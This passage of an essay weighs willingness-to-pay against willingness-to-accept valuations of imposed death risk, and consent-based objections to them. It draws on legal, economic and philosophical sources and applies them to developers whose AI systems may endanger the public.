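Calabresi and Melamed's article is mainly about what the law should do once it has decided who has a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it from its holder at a price she agrees to. Under a liability rule, they may take or destroy it if they pay a value that a court or some other public body sets, even if the holder would have asked for more.

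A property rule guarantees everyone at least her WTA, since she can refuse anything less. But bargaining can fail even when a deal would benefit everybody. Calabresi and Melamed describe a tract of land with 1,000 owners, each of whom values a plot at $8,000. The 100,000 citizens of a nearby town would each pay $100 for a park there, so the land is worth $8 million to its owners and $10 million to the town. If enough owners hold out for a share of the extra $2 million, the total price may rise above $10 million, and the town will get no park. A liability rule solves this by letting the town take the land and pay for it.

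They think accidents call for a liability rule for a similar reason. Under a property rule, every driver would have to negotiate in advance with everyone she might hit, and buy "the right to knock off an arm or a leg". This would often be so expensive that it would end many activities worth having. A developer whose product endangers the whole world would have the same difficulty on a much larger scale, and a single refusal would block the product.

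Exposing people to a risk without asking them resembles taking their land. In both cases, one party goes ahead without the owner's agreement, and a third party has to set the price afterwards. *Rethinking Legal Rights* (1986) states that people who value a right more than its holder "can compel transfers to themselves and pay damages". People who regard consent as a requirement in its own right will object whatever the price.

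Under a liability rule, a court can set the price at WTA. Calabresi and Melamed say that the official value may be what people think the original holder would have sold for. A developer could then go ahead without everyone's consent but would still owe what their consent would have cost. This is probably the most practical form of the case for WTA, because it does not give every person on earth a veto.

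Courts seldom set the price at what the owner or victim would have accepted. If Taney says that his land is worth $12,000 to him when his neighbours sold identical plots for $10,000, he may be holding out for more money or attached to the place, and nobody can easily tell which. The government therefore pays what the land is worth "objectively", knowing that this may be too little. Payments for accidents are also not readily explained by the price at which victims would have sold. Calabresi and Melamed think these payments have varied with society's views about who should have more money.

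Greene and Bornstein (2000) explain in *Precious Little Guidance* that American damages for an injury are generally meant to return the plaintiff to her previous level of functioning or, if that is impossible, to make up for the loss. A typical instruction tells jurors to award an amount that will "reasonably compensate" her, but not how to turn pain or distress into money. In one malpractice case about a permanent brain injury, the jury deliberated for three and a half hours, awarded $850,000 and complained that its task had been ambiguous.

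Lawyers have tried to fill this gap by asking about WTA. Some have described the injury to jurors as a job that pays a few dollars a day for life in exchange for constant pain, and asked whether a man would take it. Avraham (2006), in *Putting a Price on Pain-and-Suffering Damages*, reports that courts do not let lawyers ask a jury how much the victim would have required beforehand to accept certain injury, or how much the jurors themselves would want for going through it.

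In 1995, Spitzer, Edward McCaffery and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman tested what would happen if jurors did hear such a question. They asked some mock jurors to name a sum that would make an injured person whole, and others to name the price she would have demanded beforehand to suffer the injury. The second question roughly doubled the awards for pain and suffering.

Under standard theory, the two questions should have about the same answer, because WTA is the sum that would make the plaintiff whole. If jurors award half as much under the usual instruction, then either that instruction substantially undercompensates victims or asking about a price inflates the award, and we cannot tell which from the experiment. Avraham also describes the changed instructions as making jurors think of themselves as the plaintiff. To the extent that they did, sympathy may account for some of the increase,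 and taking her point of view might have raised awards even if the question had been about the period after the accident.

The injuries in the experiment were also certain, whereas someone living with an imposed risk will most likely never suffer the harm. The doubling therefore can't be used to estimate how much more a court would award for a risk if it asked about WTA. It does show that the wording of the question can change awards substantially when the injury stays the same. Giving the decision to professionals would not solve this. In eight studies with more than a thousand judges, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018, *Gains, Losses, and Judges*) found that judges too decide cases differently when the facts present losses instead of gains.

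### Whether the exposed have the right at all

The argument from ownership assumes that people have a claim to be free of the risk. The economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) gives a reason to question such assumptions. Pollution is usually described as A harming B, and the question is how to restrain A. Coase objected that restraining A harms A, so the problem is reciprocal, and we have to decide which of them may harm the other. In an example from the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes* (2023), a paper mill shares a river with a park, a boat launch and a water treatment plant. Asking only how to stop the mill from spoiling the river overlooks the people who make and buy the paper. Similarly, a public with a right to be free of AI risk could stop a developer from building something valuable, which would hurt the company and anyone its product would have helped.

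Coase is right that restrictions have victims, but his rule of avoiding the more serious harm works poorly when WTA and WTP are far apart. In an example from Hoffman and Spitzer, a smelter pollutes a homeowner's air. The homeowner would pay $100 for cleaner air but would demand $1,000 to give it up, and the equipment to clean it would cost the smelter $500. If the smelter has the right to pollute, the pollution does $100 of harm and the equipment is a waste of money. If the homeowner has the right to clean air, the pollution does $1,000 of harm and the smelter should install the equipment. So one can't assign the right by asking which harm is more serious, because the answer depends on who already has the right. The legal scholar Herbert Hovenkamp's procedure would give it to the homeowner, since $1,000 is the largest of these values, but Hoffman and Spitzer observe that it remains unclear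 why the largest value should determine who gets the right.

Coase did not run into this problem because his main example was about crops. A rancher's third steer tramples $3 worth of a farmer's harvest. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, keeping it means giving up the $3 the farmer would have paid him to get rid of it. The herd ends up the same size either way, as the Coase theorem predicts, because $3 fully replaces $3 worth of crops and the farmer's WTA and WTP are therefore equal. The people in the surveys did not think of money as a full replacement for their safety.

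Coase also held that the initial assignment of rights affects the outcome when bargaining is expensive, and bargaining between a developer and the whole public would be extremely expensive. Calabresi and Melamed suggest putting the cost of a danger on whoever can avoid it most cheaply or, if nobody knows who that is, on whoever can most cheaply correct a mistake by bargaining. A developer is better placed to investigate and reduce the risk from its systems than the people it exposes. If the law wrongly gave the developer the right, billions of people would have to raise money to buy it, and each would have a reason to let the others pay. Under a liability rule, the developer could correct the opposite mistake by paying. Both considerations favour giving the right to the public.

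Calabresi and Melamed also consider whether a right is consistent with others that people already have. If making noise in someone's ears for fun is much like beating him up for fun, a society that forbids the beating has a reason to forbid the noise. A claim not to be exposed to a serious chance of death resembles the existing right not to be attacked or poisoned much more closely than a claim to silence does. They argue that the appeal of consistency reduces to efficiency and the distribution of wealth, though they admit that explaining rights entirely in those terms does not seem "wholly satisfactory".

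The claim cannot cover every risk. Drivers endanger pedestrians every day, and nobody expects them to buy each pedestrian's consent. One reason is that most people get something similar in return, since they drive or ride in cars themselves and depend on goods delivered by road. A developer that keeps most of the gains while everyone shares the danger cannot use that defence. It would have a better defence if its products lowered each person's total risk of death, for example by curing diseases. Someone whose overall risk had fallen might have no loss to put a price on.

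## The case for using willingness to pay, or one value for both directions

Most government economists put the same value on a death that a policy causes as on a death that it prevents. They usually describe that value as a WTP, and they do not use WTA when a policy makes people less safe. They do this partly out of habit, since most safety policies aim to reduce risk. But the best argument for a single value is that a government that counts the deaths it causes at a higher value than the deaths it prevents can end up with more deaths for the same money.

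### What official guidance recommends

American federal agencies weigh the costs and benefits of regulations using Circular A-4, guidance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). In the 2003 version, OMB favoured WTP. It wrote that economists generally regard WTP as the most appropriate measure of what people give up to obtain a benefit, and that WTP is easier to measure, though it accepted that WTA can also be valid.

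Twenty years later OMB dropped this preference. Its *Circular A-4* (2023) presents WTP and WTA as "two primary frameworks" that differ in who has the good to begin with. An agency that preferred one measure but had data only on the other could use those data if it discussed the likely direction of the error. OMB warned that the gap between the measures can be large even when income effects are small, especially where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and little opportunity to learn. The release of a powerful new AI system may well involve all three. OMB also noted that both measures assume voluntary transactions, but an imposed risk is not voluntary.

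Even in this version, OMB listed loss aversion among the biases that affect people's decisions and told agencies to separate bias from true valuation when interpreting a high WTA. An agency that attributed the gap between WTA and WTP to loss aversion could therefore have adjusted WTA down towards WTP.

Viscusi, who was on the panel that reviewed the draft, thought it wrong to treat the two measures as equally valid. In *Viscusi Circular A-4 Peer Review Comments and Guidance for Future Revisions*, Viscusi (2025) argues that OMB should insist on WTP unless an agency can document that its WTA figures are valid. He thinks neither income effects nor any other account of rational behaviour can explain why WTA estimates are so high.

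The 2003 version is now in force again. An executive order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required OMB's director to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the earlier one. Cordes (2026), another of the reviewers, confirms in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the government has gone back to it. Current American guidance therefore leans towards WTP without ruling out WTA.

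In its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) uses "willingness to pay" to cover willingness to accept as well. This does no harm when the two are nearly equal, but if one is four times the other, readers need to know which one the term refers to.

British officials follow *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different options. The 2020 edition, which Designing Buildings Wiki's *Willingness to Accept* quotes, defined WTA as a way of inferring a good's value from what survey respondents would accept to give it up, and WTP as a way of inferring it from what they would pay to acquire it. These definitions don't specify which figure to use when a policy puts people in danger.

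New Zealand officials had used a WTP value for road deaths since 1991. After the survey of the late 1990s found such a large gap, they began to consider breaking with the usual practice by using very different values for projects that increase risk and projects that reduce it.

### The conservative choice

Probably the best-known practical reason for preferring WTP is that it is the conservative choice. A panel led by the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow gave this reason in 1993. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) had convened the panel after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill to advise whether surveys could value environmental damage reliably enough for the figures to be used against a polluter. The panel thought they could, under strict conditions, one of which was that surveys should ask about WTP.

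The panel applied the same principle to other parts of survey design. Where the right method was unclear, it preferred the one that tended to produce lower figures, because a few extreme answers can inflate an average enormously. The mean WTA in the New Zealand survey had this weakness. But the panel accepted that, for a spill that has already happened, the theoretically correct measure of the damage is the compensation people would require, not WTP.

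A deliberately low estimate of harm can show that a risk is too costly to impose, but not that it is acceptable. Suppose each person exposed to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would pay $1,000 to be rid of it. If a company would make $500 per person by imposing the risk, it is not worth imposing, whether or not these people would demand $4,000 to bear it. If the company would make $2,000 per person, the low figure supports going ahead, and the people exposed bear the loss if that figure is too low.

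In a lawsuit, this kind of caution protects a defendant from paying damages based on hypothetical answers. That is a reasonable aim when the evidence is poor, but victims then receive less than what the panel itself considered the correct measure of their loss.

### Three decisions about road safety

Guria and colleagues think their respondents' answers reflect real preferences, but they describe three situations in which a government acting on those preferences might make decisions that few people would be comfortable with.

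The first example concerns repeal. Guria and colleagues give no totals for it, but their other two examples use values of $4 million for a death prevented and $10 million for a death caused. Using those values, suppose a government expects a new safety rule to prevent 20 deaths a year at a cost of $60 million. The benefit is $80 million, so it adopts the rule. The rule turns out to prevent only 10 deaths, worth $40 million, so the government would not adopt it today. But repeal would take away safety that people now have, so the 10 extra deaths would be valued at $100 million. This is more than the $60 million saved, so the government keeps the rule.

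With these values, a rule that costs between $4 million and $10 million per death prevented would not be worth adopting, but would be worth keeping if it already existed. Two countries with identical roads and preferences could therefore keep different rules indefinitely because one of them once adopted a rule based on an optimistic forecast. This matters in the United States, where the executive order that restored the 2003 circular also requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one. Agencies that valued lost safety at WTA would find fewer safety rules worth repealing.

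Guria and colleagues also defend keeping the rule. People may get used to safer roads and then mind losing them more than they wanted to gain them. If they are well informed and still feel this way when shown the consequences, a government that respects their preferences should leave the rule alone. It should also be especially careful with its forecasts, because a new rule will be hard to undo.

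The same reasoning is harder to defend for an imposed risk. Suppose a company could save $6 million for every expected death it causes. If the people exposed have a WTA of $10 million per death, the company should not impose the risk. But if it does, and people come to regard the danger as normal, removing it will cost $6 million per death prevented, while their WTP will be only $4 million. The risk would then not be worth removing, even though the company should not have created it. Knetsch would avoid this result by valuing the removal at $10 million too. He would in effect use the higher value for both directions, because removing the risk repairs a loss.

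The second situation concerns a fixed budget. A project would prevent 30 deaths for $80 million. At $4 million per death, its benefits are 1.5 times its cost, but it narrowly missed out on funding because other projects did better. Repealing an old rule would save $80 million and cause 10 deaths. If those deaths are also valued at $4 million each, the repeal saves twice what it costs. The government can then spend the savings on the project, and 20 fewer people will die for the same total spending. If the 10 deaths are valued at $10 million each, the repeal costs $100 million and saves $80 million, so the rule stays, the project goes unfunded and 20 more people die than if both had gone ahead.

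Part of the trouble comes from judging the two decisions separately. Together they cost nothing, because the $80 million from the repeal pays for the project. The 30 deaths prevented are worth $120 million at the lower value, and the 10 deaths caused count for $100 million at the higher one, so the package passes even with two values. It would fail if WTA were more than three times WTP, as it was in the New Zealand survey. But if both changes affect the same people, each of them ends up safer, and it is hard to see what loss the higher value would apply to.

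The example is persuasive because the government spends the savings on the safety of the same public. Guria and colleagues acknowledge that in practice some of the savings from a repeal might go to individuals instead. Private developers usually keep what they save. If a developer saves $80 million by skipping a safety measure and causes 10 expected deaths, the money doesn't fund a road project that would prevent 30. Using the higher value then doesn't lead to more deaths. A supporter of a single value could answer that the government might tax the developer $80 million and fund the project itself. The public would then be safer on balance and the argument for a single value would apply again, but a developer can't rely on that argument while it keeps the money.

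In the third situation, some people gain safety and others lose it. A $50 million scheme would divert traffic from Area A, which has many accidents, to Area B, which has few. It would prevent 50 deaths in Area A and cause 25 in Area B. At $4 million per death, the net saving of 25 lives is worth $100 million, twice the cost. If each death in Area B is valued at $10 million instead, the scheme has benefits of $200 million and costs of $300 million, and it fails. A scheme that cost the same but prevented only 20 deaths in Area A, without endangering Area B, would pass. A smaller gap between the two values would also block the diversion, which fails at any value above $6 million for each death in Area B.

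This case is the closest of the three to an imposed risk, because the residents of Area B bear a danger for other people's benefit. Supporters of a single value can argue that a death in Area B is no worse than a death in Area A, and that someone with an equal chance of living in either place would choose the diversion because it would make her safer. The residents of Area B can reply that they already know where they live, and that the diversion puts them in more danger.

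Even so, they have a reason to accept the diversion. The same government runs the roads in both areas, and if it always chooses the scheme that prevents the most deaths, most people will probably gain over the years. This is a good reason for a government to count everybody's death equally when it trades its citizens' risks against each other. The public has no such arrangement with a private developer, which gains from the risk it imposes and has no obligation to make anybody safer later.

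### When neither side can buy out the other

The diversion also causes a problem for the theory behind cost-benefit analysis. EPA states that the practice rests on the Kaldor-Hicks test, which a policy passes if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose. But the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed different tests. A change passes Kaldor's test if the gainers could compensate the losers and still be better off. It passes Hicks's test if the losers could not afford to pay the gainers to give it up.

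When WTA and WTP are nearly equal, the two tests almost always agree. The economist James Hammitt pointed out in *Implications of the WTP-WTA Disparity for Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2015) that a large gap can make them disagree, in which case cost-benefit analysis gives no single answer. The table applies both tests to an example, the diversion, using $4 million per death for what people would pay and $10 million for what they would accept.

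| Test | Most the payers could offer | Least the others would take | Could they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldor: Area A pays Area B to accept the diversion | $200 million, less the $50 million cost = $150 million | $250 million | No |
| Hicks: Area B pays Area A to do without it | $100 million, plus the $50 million saved = $150 million | $500 million | No |

The diversion fails Kaldor's test because Area A cannot afford to compensate Area B, but it passes Hicks's test because Area B cannot afford to buy off Area A. It would pass Hicks's test even if the residents of Area A did not regard doing without the extra safety as a loss because they have not yet received it. At $4 million per death, they would still want $200 million, which is more than Area B could offer.

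The opposite conflict, in which each side could buy out the other, is impossible if nobody's WTA is lower than her WTP. Write G for the gainers and L for the losers. For both payments to be affordable, we would need

WTP(G) > WTA(L) ≥ WTP(L) > WTA(G) ≥ WTP(G),

which would make the gainers' WTP greater than itself. A large gap therefore tends to produce deadlock. If the traffic runs through Area A today, Kaldor's test favours leaving it there, and if it already runs through Area B, the test favours leaving it there too.

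If every death counts for the same amount, the tests agree, and the diversion passes both whenever that amount is above $2 million. An official can then decide without first settling who had a right to what, which avoids the circularity that Hoffman and Spitzer found in the cricket case.

But a single value does not remove the disagreement between the residents. Area B's residents still want $250 million, and a payment of $100 million, based on their WTP, would leave them $150 million short by their own account. EPA notes that everyone could gain if the compensation falls between the gainers' WTP and the losers' WTA. Here no payment could satisfy both sides, because the most that Area A could offer is less than the least that Area B would take. Officials can overlook this when the compensation is hypothetical, as it usually is in cost-benefit analysis, but a court deciding what a developer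 actually owes cannot.

Officials can also avoid combining everything into one figure. Cordes discusses a similar proposal, to give extra weight to costs and benefits that affect people on low incomes. He would first report the unweighted total and then show separately who gains and who loses, leaving any weighting to politicians. His advice applies here too, because valuing deaths in Area B at $10 million and deaths in Area A at $4 million amounts to giving the losers a weight of 2.5. The analyst would report that the diversion prevents 25 deaths on balance for $50 million and causes 25 additional deaths in Area B. The politicians could then decide whether to go ahead and what to do for Area B.

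### Which single value

The argument from consistency supports using a single value, but it does not show that the value should be WTP. The diversion and the package that replaces the old rule with the new project both pass at $4 million per death and at $10 million. A single value of $10 million would also prevent cases where a rule is worth neither adopting nor repealing.

The main reason to use the lower value is that people pay for public safety through their taxes and the prices of what they buy. A government that values preventing a death at $10 million might spend $1,000 of a taxpayer's money to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk that she would pay only $400 to remove, leaving her $600 worse off by her own account. But if her WTA really is higher, the lower value gives her too little when somebody else makes her life more dangerous.

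When a private developer owes compensation, concern for taxpayers is a weak reason to use WTP, the lower value, because the people exposed to the risk receive the money instead of paying it. They may bear some of the cost through higher prices, but many of them may never buy the product. The case for WTP here depends mainly on distrust of WTA figures. Viscusi can cite wage evidence to support that distrust, since his work on men who changed jobs found no significant gap between WTA and WTP.

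Another objection to WTP, that it puts a lower price on risks to poor people, is less serious in practice than in theory, because agencies generally apply one average VSL to everybody. Viscusi reports that if the VSL rises in proportion to income, the average for American workers is 1.9 times the VSL of a worker at the 10th percentile of income and 1.4 times that of a worker at the 25th.

A developer could pay compensation on the same basis. With an average VSL of $10 million, it would owe each person $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, although a worker at the 10th percentile would pay only about $530 to avoid that risk. Nobody could get more by exaggerating her price, but someone who would have refused any sum would receive $1,000 for a risk she never agreed to take.

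## The case that no payment suffices without consent

Some philosophers think a developer that exposes people to a risk may wrong them even if it pays each person exactly what she would have accepted beforehand. Similarly, a man who takes his neighbour's car for the weekend and leaves a fair rental fee on the doorstep has not rented it, even if the neighbour would have agreed to that price. What someone would have accepted depends on her preferences, but she has not consented unless she actually agreed. On this view, WTP and WTA both put a price on a risk that nobody has asked her to accept.

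In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick describes a person's rights as a boundary around her and asks whether others may cross it if they compensate her afterwards. Full compensation, as he defines it, leaves her no worse off than she would have been without the crossing. In standard theory that payment is her WTA, so his objections apply directly to a rule that lets companies impose risks and pay people's WTA later.

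### Who keeps the gain

Suppose the woman from the earlier examples wants $4,000 to bear a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and a company would make $10,000 by exposing her to it. If the company has to ask her first, they can settle on any price between $4,000 and $10,000, and she can expect to get some of the $6,000 difference. If it may expose her first and pay her WTA afterwards, she gets $4,000 and the company keeps the whole $6,000. Nozick objects that full compensation always sets the price that is best for the buyer, and that nobody has given a reason why the buyer should get all the gains from an exchange.

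A court could respond by awarding more than her WTA. Nozick calls the price the parties would have agreed on beforehand "market compensation", but he thinks the best way to discover that price is to let them negotiate. With a large public, the price is hard to determine even in theory. If each of 10,000 people could block a project, each could hold out for most of the gain, and there is no clear way to pick out the bargain they would have reached. Still, this objection concerns the size of the payment, and a generous enough award might overcome it.

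### Fear that nobody pays for

Nozick's other main argument is about fear, which is harder to compensate. A man who hears that somebody slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think it a good deal. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises $2,000 if he does, the man will spend the month jumping at noises. In a society that allowed assaults followed by payment, many people would live in fear without ever being attacked, and so would never be paid. No single attacker causes this general fear, so it is hard to say who should pay for it. Nozick thinks this is a reason to prohibit such acts even when the attacker would compensate his victims in full.

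The argument covers only acts that people fear. Someone who knows a stranger may take his car next month, and will compensate him fully, does not spend the month afraid. Nozick also admits that if people who grew up among random assaults could learn to tolerate the danger, fear would not be a very deep explanation of the prohibition.

Many small risks can together frighten everybody even if no single one would frighten anyone. Banning every risky act would be too strict, so somebody has to decide which ones may continue. Nozick observes that mining and trains can endanger a passer-by as much as Russian roulette played with enough empty chambers, and that people may allow mining and trains because they are more valuable than the game.

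He does not conclude that every crossing requires consent. Sometimes nobody can identify the victims in advance, or asking them would cost more than the act is worth. Prohibiting crossings in those cases would sacrifice large benefits. He is unwilling to permit crossings for marginal benefits just because asking is expensive, but he has no precise principle for deciding when the benefits are large enough.

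Nozick lists three rules for risky acts: prohibit the act, allow it if the agent compensates those who are actually harmed, or allow it if the agent compensates everyone who was exposed. Compensating only the people harmed is much cheaper to administer, but it does little for someone who dies. Nozick suggests that people could sell, while still alive, the right to the payment that would be due if they were killed. If a company would owe a woman's estate $10 million for killing her, and the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, she could sell the right for up to $1,000. This works only if the company and the courts survive the accident. After a catastrophe that killed most people, there might be nobody left to pay or to collect, so the practical choice would be between prohibition and payment in advance.

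### A right not to be put at risk

Nozick doubted that a theory of natural rights could be used to determine how small a risk must be before imposing it violates nobody's rights. If stealing a penny violates a right, it is not obvious why imposing a tiny chance of serious harm would not. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts this and argues that people have a right against others imposing any risk of harm on them, however small. He avoids banning all risky acts by denying that rights are absolute. For example, if you are away and I suddenly need some of your medicine to save my life, I may take it, but I owe you compensation.

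On McCarthy's account, imposing a risk without consent is permissible if the good it does sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person exposed. He measures that burden by multiplying the harm by its probability. The person imposing the risk should normally ask first, even if she may go ahead after a refusal, but need not if asking would be too onerous. Very little good is enough to justify the tiny risks of everyday driving, but perhaps no amount would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation, except in cases like self-defence.

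McCarthy argues against limiting the right to high risks, and his argument is important for any danger that a whole public shares. He imagines a man who can dump a toxic chemical either in his neighbour's pond, giving the neighbour a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, or in a river, giving a million people a 1 in a million risk each. If the right covered only risks of 1 in 100,000 or more, using the river would infringe nobody's rights, even though the expected number of deaths would be 1 for the river and only 0.00001 for the pond.

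Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, raises a problem for an unlimited right against risk imposition. Making toast slightly increases the chance of a fire that kills the neighbours. If this infringes their rights, then a desire for toast can justify infringing a right, and rights seem to carry very little weight.

McCarthy still requires the person who imposes a risk to compensate for it. He prefers that this person guarantee full compensation to anyone who suffers the harm and pay the others nothing. This avoids a payment for every exposure, and it avoids disputes about the probability of harm because nobody has to estimate it. For a risk of death, though, the guarantee fails if no payment can compensate the person who dies. The alternative is to pay everyone exposed, which again raises the question of how much to pay.

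Neither Nozick's fear argument nor McCarthy's theory fully explains what is wrong with a risk that the victim never notices and that never harms her. Oberdiek (2012) argues in *The Moral Significance of Risking* that imposing a risk on someone always affects her non-material interest in autonomy. Rowe explains in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?* that, on Oberdiek's account, a risk can set back her interest in having enough safe options from which to plan her life. Somebody who lays traps along a path takes a safe route away from her, even if she never walks there.

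A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, finds this unconvincing because a risk seems to "limit" a person's options only metaphorically. Someone who knows nothing about the traps can still choose the path, and she may reach the end unharmed. The metaphor fits better when a danger covers the whole planet, because no choice would let her escape it. But if the risk is very small, it is hard to see which of her plans it interferes with.

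### Refusals as vetoes

Economists who treat WTA as a number have to treat a refusal as an infinite WTA, meaning that the person thinks no amount of money could make up for the risk. For someone who thinks that consent matters in its own right, a refusal can instead be a veto, which doesn't show how bad the person refusing thinks the risk is. She may accept the risk for nothing, for instance by joining a vaccine trial to help others, and still turn down every offer to buy her consent.

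This affects what an analyst should do with refusals. In the New Zealand survey, more than 90 of the 510 respondents refused to accept a 20 per cent increase in road risk for any sum. The table shows the results of several ways of treating these refusals, calculated from the figures reported earlier. The last three rows are for a hypothetical vote by all 510 on the increase, with everyone receiving the same annual payment if it passes.

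| Treatment of refusals | Result, in New Zealand dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | Mean WTA of $3,300 or less |
| Count each as $20,000 | Mean WTA of $6,280 |
| Count each as $50,000 | Mean WTA above $11,500 |
| Simple majority vote | Passes at slightly above $2,250 |
| Two-thirds majority vote | Passes at $5,000 or less |
| Nine-tenths majority vote | Fails at any price |

Excluding refusals makes sense if they are mistakes or misunderstandings, but if they are vetoes, it removes the people who object most. A cap keeps these people in the sample but assigns them a price they have rejected.

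The median needs no cap, but it is the price at which half the respondents would agree, so setting compensation at the median resembles taking a majority vote. Someone who would never agree counts the same as someone who wants $3,000. In Greensboro, most shoppers refused a riskier product at any price, so no payment would have got even a simple majority to agree.

None of these treatments is consistent with an individual veto, which makes a single refusal decisive. Under that rule, the analyst would report only how many people refused. But a survey answer is weak evidence of a veto. Respondents lose nothing by giving it, and someone who rejects a more dangerous area to live in is not necessarily claiming a right to stop everyone else from accepting the danger.

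### Money for a nuclear waste site

The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste repository in their community, first without payment and then with it. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about their 1997 paper *The Cost of Price Incentives*, support in a survey of 305 residents fell from 50.8 per cent without payment to 24.6 per cent with it. In another survey, of 206 residents, it fell from 41.0 to 27.4 per cent. The size of the payment offered did not affect support.

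The first survey implies that about 155 people would have accepted the site without payment and about 75 would have accepted it with a payment, so at least 80 changed from yes to no. Standard theory cannot explain this if their view of the site stayed the same. Someone who accepts a risk without payment has a WTA of zero or less, so offering her money should only make her more willing.

Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996), in *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard*, explain the fall in acceptance by arguing that people reject bribes and that payment crowds out public spirit. A resident who would have taken the waste as a duty to the country may see the request as a commercial offer, and not a very attractive one, once it comes with money. This fits a veto better than an infinite price, since many of these people were willing to accept the risk without payment but not in exchange for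 it.

There are other explanations. People may have taken the offer as a sign that the site was more dangerous than they had thought. This could be true even though larger offers did no better, because a larger payment could also suggest a greater danger, which could cancel out the appeal of the extra money. Some people may have been holding out for more money, though larger offers should then have attracted more of them. These were also survey answers, so nobody lost money by saying no.

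Evidence from other places is mixed. A 1980 survey of rural Wisconsin residents found limited evidence that incentives can increase support for nuclear waste facilities, possibly only if residents also have a safety guarantee and some local control. Cohen and colleagues (2016), among others, suggest that compensating a host community may help avoid opposition to a project.

Frey and colleagues themselves describe a "compensation cycle" that may eventually win a community's support. Their title alludes to Friedrich Dürrenmatt's play *The Visit*, in which a rich old woman offers a town a fortune for a man's death. The townspeople refuse indignantly but gradually come to accept, a change Dürrenmatt does not endorse. An early refusal may therefore be a poor guide to what a community will do later.

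The Swiss result may also depend on the kind of project. Nuclear waste already exists and has to go somewhere, so residents can regard accepting it as a public duty. They have less reason to feel such a duty toward a company that endangers them for profit, and an offer of money would then crowd out less public spirit.

### If everyone can say no

The standard objection to requiring consent is that it would forbid almost everything, including driving and flying. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, examines two replies. The first is that only risks above some threshold violate rights. The second is that rights are not absolute, but every infringement creates a duty to compensate. McCarthy holds a version of this second view.

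Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, agrees that a veto for everyone would produce a society of stalemates. Such a veto also gives no guidance when every option endangers somebody. In one of his examples, gas is leaking in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90 per cent chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If everyone has a veto, the repairman can block the first option and any neighbour can block the second.

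Hansson nevertheless starts from a right not to be put at risk by others. He calls it a prima facie right, meaning that it holds unless something overrides it, and tries out a series of rules to find a suitable exception.

1. A risk is acceptable if somebody gains more than the exposed person loses. He rejects this because it allows one person to be endangered purely for another's benefit.
2. A risk is acceptable if the exposed person herself gains more from it than she loses. This would ban most traffic, since a stranger's car journey does nothing for her.
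3. A risk is also acceptable if it belongs to a system in which several people bear the same risk and she gains overall. Drivers can now endanger each other, because each benefits from being allowed to drive.
4. The risks need not be the same. One person may live near a factory whose product only others use, while using a product from a factory that endangers somebody else.
5. The system must also be fair. Otherwise a protected upper class could leave the dangerous work to a lower class that was only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

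His final rule therefore allows a risk only within a fair system of shared risk-taking from which the exposed person herself benefits. The rule requires a justification addressed to each person but not her actual consent, so a single objector cannot stop the traffic. A developer that exposed one woman to a risk would have to show that she too gains from the whole arrangement and gets a fair share of the advantages. It could not justify the risk to her by citing larger benefits for its customers.

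Hansson calls this proposal preliminary, and it leaves open what counts as a fair share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) adds that a fair system may have to make up for inequalities that disease and disability cause. The legal scholar Charles Fried makes a similar proposal, under which people allow each other to impose normal risks of death. Nozick objects that a child who dies in traffic has borne the risk without ever getting the benefits that adults receive for it.

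An exchange of this kind works best when people face many separate small risks and most people live to enjoy the benefits. One catastrophe could end the exchange before its benefits arrive. Hansson notes that the harm of a nuclear war could not be levelled out over many decisions, even if everyone followed the same rule for every decision. He uses this point to argue against maximizing expected utility, but it is also a problem for his own rule if the fairness of the system depends on later benefits.

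His rule also gives money a role again, because if a risky project brings large gains to a few people, a payment to everyone else could help make it fair. Someone who accepts Hansson's reply must therefore give up the claim that payment without individual consent is never enough, but can still hold that WTA alone is not enough, because a payment that only just offsets the risk leaves the exposed person no better off.

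### Letting the public decide

Nobody could negotiate with every person on earth, but a legislature or referendum could approve or reject a risk before anyone imposes it. A public body could also bargain over the price in advance and demand a share of the gain, which would meet Nozick's objection about who benefits. No single person could then hold out for most of the profit. Voting may also influence how people approach the decision, since *From the Price to the Crowding Effect* (Frey 1997) reports that direct participation through referendums tends to raise civic virtue.

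People who vote against a risk have not consented to it, even if the majority approves it. If the New Zealand respondents had voted to accept the increase in road risk for slightly more than $2,250 a year, almost half would have received less than they wanted, and more than 90 would have faced a risk they had refused at any price. People who accept majority decisions about taxes or war may also accept them about imposed risk. But Hansson's fairness condition limits what a majority may approve. If 60 per cent of voters belonged to the protected class in his example, they could vote to assign all the dangerous work to the other 40 per cent, which would still be unfair.

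Who can vote also matters. Children cannot, and people usually have no say in another country's decisions. A town can hold a meaningful vote on a waste site if most of the people in danger live there. If a developer's systems endanger people everywhere, the legislature of the developer's country has the authority to accept the risk for its own citizens, but not for anyone else.

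## Whether the gap reflects a stable preference or a way of answering

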